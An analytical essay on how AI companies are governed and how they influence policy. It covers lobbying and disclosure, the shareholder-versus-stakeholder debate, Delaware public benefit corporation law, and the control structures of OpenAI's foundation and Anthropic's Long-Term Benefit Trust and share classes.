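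Leading the Future's nonprofit arm announced a $10 million advertising campaign for federal pre-emption of state AI laws. The industry reasonably argues that complying with fifty different laws is expensive, especially for a small company. But NDTV Profit notes that blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one, so a group that opposes state laws and can also delay a federal one may leave the country with neither in the meantime.

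Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, yet Anthropic's own draft bill in 2026 would override some state laws. He could fairly reply that replacing state laws with a federal one is different from banning them and putting nothing in their place. The strength of that reply depends on how strong the federal law is. A reworked version of the FRONTIER Act would avoid the dispute by overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A company that objects to this presumably wants a limit on how strict the rules can be, as well as a single set of rules.

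### What the money buys

The best evidence is that money buys access. In a field experiment that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. Because the offices were chosen at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to donors being better informed or more persistent.

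Access to officials doesn't guarantee influence over policy. Nvidia looks like the strongest example of successful lobbying, though other factors may explain the result. It spent nearly eight times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, and that December, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Huang also had a close relationship with Trump, which would not appear in any filing, and the administration may have had its own reasons for wanting the sales. Heavy spending can also fail completely, as it did when the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws was defeated.

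### The companies' defence

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and a company subject to a badly drafted rule may be the first to notice the mistake. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its newest models, it was natural for the company to send people to Washington to argue. These are good reasons not to ban lobbying, but they don't entitle companies to keep their requests secret.

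Companies can also say they have to spend because their rivals do. Larsen said he got involved because of threats from OpenAI's side, and Carson describes a contest between two philosophical movements that both have wealthy supporters. Rivals' spending may partly cancel out when they want opposite things, as they did in New York, but not when they want the same thing. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. This could help them warn each other about dangers, but it might also make it easier to form a cartel. If the other frontier companies want this protection too, nobody with comparable money is likely to argue against it.

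### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

Congress could fix several of the gaps in the filings by requiring companies to state their position on each bill, attach any wording they proposed, and name the offices they contacted. It could also make them report within days when a vote is near, since a quarterly filing may come out after the decision. For election spending, the most useful change would be to make nonprofits that pay for political advertising name their large donors. Even without a new law, a legislator can ask every company that visits her to put its requests in writing, and then publish them.

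Disclosure does less to address the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies it regulates. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. Such a move isn't improper in itself, and companies and governments each need people who understand the other. The worry is that an official who hopes for a job in the industry may regulate it too lightly, and that a former official can get access to policymakers that other people can't.

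The usual remedy is a cooling-off period. Federal law already bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years, and former House members for one. Senior officials in the executive branch generally can't lobby their old department for a year. These rules restrict contact with former colleagues, so a former official can usually advise a company's lobbyists immediately. Banning former officials from working for the industry at all would close this gap, but it might deter the engineers an agency most needs, because few would accept two years without work in their field. A narrower rule would cover only officials who had made decisions about a particular company, and the government could pay them while they wait.

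People also bring financial interests with them when they enter government. Issue One reports that David Sacks and his venture capital firm kept more than 400 investments in AI-related companies while he was helping to set the administration's AI policy. To avoid that conflict, he would have to sell the investments or stay out of decisions that affect them, because a cooling-off period would apply only after he leaves.

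## Legal forms that restrain profit

A company can also try to restrain its own pursuit of profit through its legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written a public purpose into their charters (the documents that create a company and set its basic rules) and given people other than ordinary investors power over their boards. How well this can work depends partly on whom directors should serve, which is an old dispute.

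### Shareholders first

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for profit in a 1970 essay for the New York Times Magazine. He argued that an executive works for the company's owners, who generally want it to make as much money as it can within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires is spending other people's money. The executive is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to use the proceeds, without having been elected to do either.

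*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, recounts a reply to Friedman by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Friedman's argument works best if shareholders who dislike pollution can use their profits to clean it up. But it is often cheaper to avoid burning coal than to remove the pollution afterwards, and governments can't make companies pay for every externality. Hart and Zingales concluded that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, including their moral preferences, and not only the share price. Their reasoning applies well to an AI model that helps someone start an epidemic, since shareholders couldn't use their profits to undo the damage.

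Friedman's objection is also weaker against a company that announces its mission before it sells any shares, because its investors have agreed to give up some profit. He also relied on the law to limit what companies do, but this is less reassuring when companies help write the law.

*Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919) is one of two court cases usually cited for the principle that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, saying he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court relied on the principle of stockholder profit when it made the company pay out about $19 million. But it let Ford go ahead with a planned expansion because, it said, judges are not business experts.

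The two men who controlled Craigslist, a website that carried most advertisements for free, adopted a takeover defence to preserve its culture of public service. eBay, a minority shareholder, challenged the defence, and a Delaware judge struck it down in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). He wrote that directors who choose the for-profit form can't openly pursue a policy of not maximising the company's value for its stockholders.

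Both decisions are narrower than people often assume. Ford and the Craigslist directors more or less admitted that they weren't trying to enrich the other shareholders, which few boards would do. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess directors who decide carefully and without a conflict of interest. A board that delayed a model's release to protect the company's reputation would probably win if shareholders sued. *Amoral Drift* notes that the rule already lets directors of an ordinary corporation consider the interests of people other than shareholders. Shareholders' power to replace the board probably restrains generous directors more than the threat of a lawsuit does.

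### Everybody's interests

Stakeholder theory is the view that a company should be run for everyone its decisions affect. The philosopher R. Edward Freeman popularised it in a 1984 book. Workers, suppliers and neighbours take risks, as shareholders do, and contracts only partly protect them. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of American chief executives, endorsed a version of this view.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, called the approach inadequate and "substantially counterproductive." Their main argument is that shareholders elect the directors and the share price affects executives' pay, but directors and executives have no comparable incentive to help workers or the public. Adding more goals also makes directors harder to hold accountable, because a board can excuse a missed profit target by citing safety, or neglect of safety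 by citing jobs.

In a newspaper article, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) argued that corporate leaders use stakeholder arguments to win more deference from investors, and perhaps to reduce pressure for regulation. An AI company's public-spirited charter could also reduce that pressure, even if its founders were sincere, because legislators may conclude that the company needs less supervision.

Wachtell Lipton's *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020) rejects Bebchuk's criticism of stakeholder governance and repeats the law firm's call to abandon shareholder primacy. The firm advises corporate boards, which would gain freedom from such a change, so it has its own interest in the outcome. A better reply to the criticism is that a company can change its directors' incentives. If directors favour profit because shareholders elect them, somebody else could elect some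 or all of them.

### Five forms compared

The table gives the usual legal position in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, though a company's charter can change much of it. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The one in the table holds shares that elect some of a company's directors.

| Form | What those in charge must weigh | Who can remove them | Who can sue if they neglect it | What a buyer can override |
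|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders' financial interest | A majority of shareholders | Any shareholder | Any mission, after buying most of the votes |
| Founder control through special shares | Shareholders' financial interest | The founders | Any shareholder | Nothing while the founders keep their votes, everything once they sell |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders' money, the people affected and a stated public benefit | A majority of shareholders | Shareholders above an ownership threshold | The directors and the stated benefit, with a majority vote |
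| Nonprofit parent | The parent's mission | Usually their fellow directors | The state attorney general or another director | Nothing without the parent's consent |
| Purpose trust | The trust's stated purpose | Whoever the trust document names, often the other trustees | An enforcer chosen in the trust document or by a court | Whatever the trust document lets shareholders change |

Hart and Zingales list special shares among the ways to keep a company faithful to a mission, but these shares protect whatever the founders want, even if that is only profit. A PBC has a stated purpose, but ordinary shareholders still control its board. Companies can combine the forms to address some of these weaknesses, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do.

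A nonprofit parent or a trust can resist a buyer, but holding either to its mission may be hard. Tallarita pointed out in ProMarket in 2024 that state attorneys general are usually the only outsiders who can enforce a nonprofit's duties, and that they are too busy and understaffed to do it much. A purpose trust needs an enforcer with a reason to act. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce the terms of its trust. *Amoral Drift* calls this curious, because shareholders might well sue trustees who cost them money but presumably not those who allowed unsafe, profitable decisions.

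### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation, so most of ordinary company law still applies to it. The special rules are short:

- Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit.
- Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' pecuniary interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit.
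- Section 365(b) protects a balancing decision that is "informed and disinterested," unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Directors owe no legal duty to the people whom the benefit is supposed to help.
- Section 365(c) provides that, without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty, unless the charter says otherwise. The charter can therefore shield directors from paying damages. Owning the company's shares isn't by itself a conflict for this purpose.
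- Section 366 requires a report to stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years. An outside check is optional unless the company's own rules demand one.
- Section 367 limits who can sue.

The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together, on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. An earlier version, *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, but the current text covers any action to enforce the balancing duty. According to Open Casebook, a collection of law-teaching materials, shareholders in an ordinary corporation need no minimum stake to sue on its behalf.

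Before Anthropic listed its shares, shareholders needed a 2% stake to challenge its decisions, which was worth $7.6 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. Since the listing, a $2 million stake has been enough, which was about one share in 750,000 at the offer price. A charity worried about AI safety could buy that many shares and challenge decisions made after the purchase.

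A lawsuit over how a public benefit corporation's board balanced profit against other interests would probably lose, because the law doesn't say how much weight each interest should get. Suppose launching a product early gives the owners an expected gain of $1 billion and everyone else an expected loss of $4 billion. A board that gave the owners' money 81% of the weight would launch, and one that gave it 79% would wait. Either board could probably defend its decision in court. Even a plaintiff who won might get only an order for the board to reconsider, with no damages from the directors.

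People harmed by an AI system have the best reason to enforce the company's public purpose, but they can't sue to do so unless they own enough of its shares. They may still have an ordinary injury claim. Shareholders who can sue usually gain from the profits they would be complaining about. *Amoral Drift* reports very little public litigation over directors' duty to pursue a public purpose, and this may reflect the difficulty of suing more than their good behaviour.

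The stated purpose isn't permanent either. Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds vote before a PBC could drop it, but now a majority of the votes is enough unless the charter requires more. The PBC form mostly gives directors permission to sacrifice profit, so it helps a board that wants to be careful but does little to restrain other boards.

Tallarita doubts that a more detailed contract would solve the problem, because no contract can specify in advance which chief executive to appoint, when to dismiss her, or how to balance safety against revenue in a situation nobody foresaw. He proposes that AI companies disclose as much about their ownership, pay and major contracts as listed companies do, and that outsiders be given both the power and an incentive to enforce the mission. He admits that this may be impossible.

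### Amoral drift

Even a company with well-designed rules can move back towards profit. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift," and their explanation begins with a takeover. Suppose a bidder offers $110 for each $100 share and plans to scrap a company's safety tests. A shareholder with ten shares would give up $1,000 to keep the tests, but her shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Selling gains her $100, while that chance of saving the tests is worth ten cents to her, so she sells. If the others do the same, the tests disappear although every shareholder would have preferred to keep them. A board that expects such a bid may cut the tests itself to keep the share price up and deter the bidder.

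*Amoral Drift* argues that this explanation misses the main danger at AI companies, which were still private when the chapter appeared. Their founders guarded against outside shareholders but paid employees and suppliers in shares. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders" because they want the company to grow and can cripple it by leaving.

Skilled AI developers are the first source of this pressure. They can easily find other jobs, and their shares may be worth a fortune. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two occasions when its employees could sell some of their shares. A board that threatens such gains may lose its staff, as OpenAI's board nearly did when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

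AI companies also need enormous amounts of money and computing power. Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Competition makes the threat of losing staff or investors more serious, because those who dislike a company's caution can move to a less cautious rival.

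The chapter describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation, and a single crisis can't establish a general law. Employees with valuable shares also don't always push for profit. OpenAI's staff, for example, objected strongly to Greg Brockman's political spending. Still, the theory explains why changing who elects the board may not change much. Anthropic's listing has since added public shareholders to the superstakeholders, although the founders' votes protect the company from a hostile bid.

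*Amoral Drift* considers three remedies. A company could give employees more shares if it met its safety targets, but someone would have to measure safety, and the worst dangers might appear long after the usual three-year award had paid out. It could also issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons them. It could use the money from either to pay staff in cash, but it would be hard to find enough lenders willing to accept a lower return for the sake of safety. *Amoral Drift* concludes that if people believe AI is seriously dangerous, they shouldn't leave the problem to private arrangements.

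### Guardians who do too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) warn that the people protecting a company's mission may go too far, whereas most critics of these structures expect them to give in to profit. At OpenAI and Anthropic, investors supply the money while "self-appointed mission guardians" decide, directly or indirectly, how much profit to give up. These guardians choose their own successors, and a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to reward them for reaching it. Fried and Reiter fear "double trouble," in which guardians harm both investors and the mission.

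They found only one earlier company with a similar conflict built in. Hershey and Novo Nordisk also have controlling bodies with charitable aims, but those bodies rely on the companies' profits to fund a school or medical research. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors whose interests could conflict with their aims.

The earlier case is Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream maker known for its progressive politics, which Unilever bought in 2000. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to a special eleven-seat board. Nine independent directors elected their own successors, and only they could remove one of the nine. They looked after the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

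The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. In July 2021, the board decided over Unilever's objections not to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli manufacturer, because the board opposed sales in territory that Israel has held since 1967. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, though the company had also just published disappointing results.

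In June 2022 Unilever transferred the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories to the manufacturer, including the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The manufacturer can now sell the ice cream there indefinitely, the opposite of what Ben & Jerry's directors wanted. They sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a retroactive term limit on the Ben & Jerry's board that forced out the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. Former directors have challenged the changes in court.

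Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where most of the directors who dismissed Altman soon lost their seats. But they study only three companies, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter also give little weight to what the guardians may have achieved earlier. The Ben & Jerry's board, for instance, says it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

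The case could equally show that the guardians had too little power, since they could announce a boycott but couldn't stop Unilever from handing over the assets they needed to carry it out. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) similarly argues that a mission-driven subsidiary is dangerously exposed to a parent company with different aims. Guardians who controlled the whole business might have served their mission better, though investors might have done worse.

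### Who should hold the kill switch

Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of shareholders dismiss the guardians. Anthropic's trust has one, although the company hadn't disclosed the required majority when Fried and Reiter wrote. The two expect guardians to avoid unreasonable decisions for fear of losing their jobs. They also think investors would hesitate to use the switch if humanity were really in danger, partly because of the public criticism and government action that might follow.

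An obvious objection to the switch is that it puts the guardians back under the influence of the investors the form was meant to protect them from. It can do so even if no one uses it. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that if investors really dislike the guardians' plans, "I expect the guardians will back off." An outsider who saw a quiet board couldn't tell whether the guardians had found nothing to object to or had decided not to risk objecting.

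Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch would substantially weaken guardians' ability to protect society. Their confidence in investors is least convincing when evidence of danger is unclear, as it usually is before a disaster. Shareholders who stand to lose billions from a delay may sincerely believe the risk is small, much as the auditors in the bias experiments favoured the companies they imagined working for.

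But guardians whom nobody can remove are a problem too, especially if they turn out to be foolish or corrupt. A charter could let investors remove them only if the investors publish their reasons and persuade a court or an independent panel that the guardians abused their position. This would be slower than letting investors decide alone, and they might pay less for the shares. It would still give investors some protection against a board like the one at Ben & Jerry's, without letting them dismiss guardians merely for costing them money.

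No version of the switch deals with competition. Fried and Reiter point out that guardians at one or two companies may do society little good if other companies take up the profitable projects they refuse. A good charter at one company is therefore no substitute for rules that bind its rivals.

### Questions to ask about a charter

A director, investor or legislator can test a company's legal form by asking a few questions about its charter and any trust or shareholder agreement attached to it:

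1. Does safety ever come before profit, or may directors balance the two however they like?
2. Who can remove a majority of the directors, and who chooses those people?
3. Which decisions need the consent of a director whom investors elected?
4. Who can change the mission or dismiss its guardians, and by what vote?
5. Who can sue if the company neglects its mission, would that person gain from suing, and what could a court order?
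6. Could the company sell or license its models to someone whom the mission doesn't bind?
7. Which directors, employees and suppliers own shares, and could any of them stop the company from operating?
8. Which of these documents can the public read?

If the company keeps a document secret, the safest assumption is that the document does not protect the public. The company can easily correct that assumption by publishing the document.

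## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and at each company a body with a public mission chooses most or all of the directors. The other questions about a charter have quite different answers at the two companies. The table describes both companies after Anthropic's listing in November 2026, but OpenAI's percentages are from October 2025 and later fundraising will have changed them.

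| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the directors? | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, picks all of them | The Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four, and the co-founders' votes decide the other three |
| Who picks the people above the board? | The foundation's own directors | The trustees |
| Who can change these rules? | The foundation and the company, after notifying two state attorneys general | The co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
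| Who gains from profit? | The foundation (about 26%), Microsoft (about 27%), employees and other investors (47%) | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%), the co-founders (about 10%), employees and other investors |

### OpenAI's first two structures

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, announced $1 billion in pledges, but the nonprofit eventually received about $130 million. It had no owners, and its directors chose their own successors.

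Donations on that scale couldn't pay for large models. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. If a $10 million investment turned out to be worth $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. The cap did little to weaken the profit motive before returns reached it, because an investor hoping for a tenfold return has the same reasons to want growth with or without a cap.

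The rules about control were stricter. Investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit board that governed the company. Most directors had to have no financial stake in the company, and only those directors could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board could formally dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a model, regardless of the cost to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

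### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Three directors left during 2023 and the board didn't replace them, so by November it had six members. On 17 November, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Toner, McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

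The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they lost control within days. Investors pressed for his return over the weekend. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group and was ready to take their colleagues too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would come back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

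The directors had formal authority over a company whose value lay mostly in people who could leave and technology that Microsoft already had the right to use. If they had held out, they might have been left governing a company with almost no staff. The employees also had a financial reason to side with Altman, because they were about to sell some of their shares and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without him. But money probably wasn't their only reason. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it had dismissed him.

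This makes the crisis a weaker test of profit against safety than it first appears. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm blamed a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. Toner and McCauley have given a harsher account of Altman's conduct, and OpenAI never published the full review. A board that withheld a dangerous model and released the model's test results might have kept more of its staff, but it would still have needed a chief executive they were willing to work for, and the directors in 2023 didn't have one ready.

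### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, examined the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI was also under pressure to restructure, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could sharply cut its investment if OpenAI didn't do so by the end of the year.

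The recapitalisation took effect on 28 October 2025 and abolished the profit caps, so the investor in the earlier example would now keep the whole $3 billion. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation is probably better off than before if OpenAI does moderately well, but worse off if it does spectacularly well, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

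The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal on several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
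- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board but doesn't sit on it.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

The second condition is stronger than ordinary PBC law, which only requires directors to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. Its effect depends on what counts as a safety question, which the directors will usually be the first to decide. A model that might help someone make a weapon clearly raises one. It's less obvious whether a chatbot does so by keeping lonely people talking for hours, and the commercial temptation may be greater in that case.

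A larger weakness is that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company. In October 2025, Kolter was the only foundation director who wasn't also a company director, and Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two such directors. Directors who approved a launch at the company are unlikely to use the foundation's power to remove themselves for it. The safety committee is more independent, but the foundation's board chooses its members.

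The foundation also has its own financial interest. If withholding a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, a $130 billion stake would lose $6.5 billion that could have paid for medical research or other grants. The foundation's directors may see that as a loss to humanity, which makes the conflict of interest harder to notice.

### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's listing plans

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded xAI, a competitor. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had taken tens of millions of dollars in donations from him on the promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which the board rejected. A month later, a federal judge in California refused to block the restructuring while the case continued.

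The agreement with the attorneys general was still in place in June 2026. Whatever the merits of his claim, Musk clearly also stood to gain from slowing down a competitor. Few others could have brought such a case, because most people gave OpenAI nothing and so have no broken promise to sue over.

OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. A listing could weaken the 2025 conditions. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. The attorneys general could refuse, but they would be turning down a very large employer while its investors and staff were waiting to be paid.

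### Anthropic's trust as its founders designed it

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company in 2021. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that they wanted more than a public benefit corporation because that legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them any incentive to serve it. Anthropic therefore created the trust in 2023. The trust was to elect one director at first and, in stages, a majority of the board.

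The founders also gave investors a way to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by lawyers who advised the company, calls the trust a modest experiment and describes three ways to amend the arrangement. Two required the trustees' consent. The third was a vote by a supermajority of stockholders, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more.

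Anthropic didn't publish the agreement governing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so outsiders couldn't tell how easily investors could end the arrangement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that the agreement would plainly show the trust had no real power. It also cited OpenAI as a warning against assuming that formal power over an AI company is real power. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no provision in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism had to be in the still-unpublished agreement.

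### The five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that a company must submit to US regulators before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders, employees and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
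| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

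The "general vote" covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic went public on these terms and announced on 20 November that it had closed the offering, after selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

The F share separates control from wealth almost completely. Each of the seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, has one vote on how to use it, so any four can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, it generally follows the split among the Class A votes. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep their vote. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

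The seven also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion of them, including some options and shares that Dario Amodei votes on behalf of others. At least a third of the company's stock is non-voting Class N, so these holdings probably bring the co-founders' combined share of the general vote to nearly 60%. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their economic stake at about 10%, worth almost $150 billion at the offer price.

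The founders can lose their control. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450 days begin, after which Anthropic takes back the F share without paying for it. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. But they couldn't replace the board quickly, because it would be divided into three groups serving three-year terms. Companies have often used this structure to discourage hostile takeovers, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

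### Who fills the seventh seat

Before the listing, common shareholders elected two of Anthropic's seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had the right to elect four. Since the listing, the general vote has elected three directors and the trust four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which cites the final prospectus. The founders have therefore gained control of the seat that investors used to elect.

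The trust's majority, four of seven seats, is a little less secure than it sounds. Zinner reports that one of the four requires an additional approval. If the founders or the rest of the board controlled that approval, they could keep the seat empty by rejecting every candidate.

Jay Kreps, whom the trust had appointed to the board, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that his seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. While the seat was vacant, the trust's directors couldn't outvote the other three, and Dario Amodei could decide a tied vote.

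The trustees choose each other by majority vote for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. They have to notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint someone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires its members to be independent directors, but exempts Anthropic because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company." Advance notice gives her a chance to argue against, though not veto, a trustee who might later help to remove directors she prefers.

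### What could end the trust

According to press accounts from before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The S-1 changes whose votes matter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Overruling the trust is probably one of the limited matters on which Class E shares vote.

If he is right, outside investors have mostly lost the kill switch that Fried and Reiter praised. Class A shareholders have only 49.9% of the general vote, so they couldn't form even a simple majority without the founders. This answers one objection to the earlier design, that trustees might give in to investors who could dismiss them. But it gives the power to people who would also lose a great deal if the share price fell. Employees are the first of the "superstakeholders" in *Amoral Drift*, and the new structure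 gives them a formal role in overruling the trust, in addition to their ability to leave.

The S-1 also covers the possibility that the T share ends up with someone who doesn't support Anthropic's mission. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This is weak protection, because a PBC's duties are rarely enforced.

### A profitable model that the board wants to withhold

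Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each have a new model that would earn $1 billion a week. Tests suggest that either model could help someone attack a power grid, but the evidence is uncertain, and each board wants to withhold its company's model.

OpenAI's board can withhold a model on safety grounds by a majority vote. A shareholder who sued over the lost profit would have a weak case, because the directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. Investors cannot dismiss the directors, but the foundation can. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so it would probably do this only if those directors changed their minds. If the board wanted to release the model, the foundation's safety committee could still stop it.

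The pressure to reverse the decision would come from outside the legal structure, as it did in 2023. Employees could threaten to leave, and investors could refuse to provide more money. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so it may still be able to use a model that OpenAI keeps from the public. The attorneys general could object if the foundation gave in by weakening the committee, but they are less likely to notice if it instead appointed a more agreeable chair.

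At Anthropic, if the trust's four directors want to withhold the model, they can outvote the other three. The founders can't remove them with their 50.1%, nor can Class A shareholders, however many shares they hold. Amazon and Google have no general vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. That would be a strong reason to release a profitable model if Anthropic needed the money. At present it probably doesn't, because it expects to keep about $117 billion of what it raised, which alone would cover its commitments due within a year.

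The founders and employees could overrule the trust if enough of them agreed. Most employees can't sell the bulk of their shares until up to 180 days after the listing, so if the board withheld a model during that period, they would have to hold those shares while the price fell. Some would accept that, since many joined Anthropic because of its concern about safety. Others might think that the danger was small and that the trust's directors, who don't build models, had misread the tests.

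If the founders want to withhold the model and the trust's directors want to release it, the directors can outvote them. But because the founders run the company, the board would have to appoint executives who were willing to release the model, and might lose much of the staff. Either side can therefore probably delay a release. It is much harder to see who inside Anthropic could stop a release that both sides wanted. The board has a safety and risk committee, but in October its members were two of the trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

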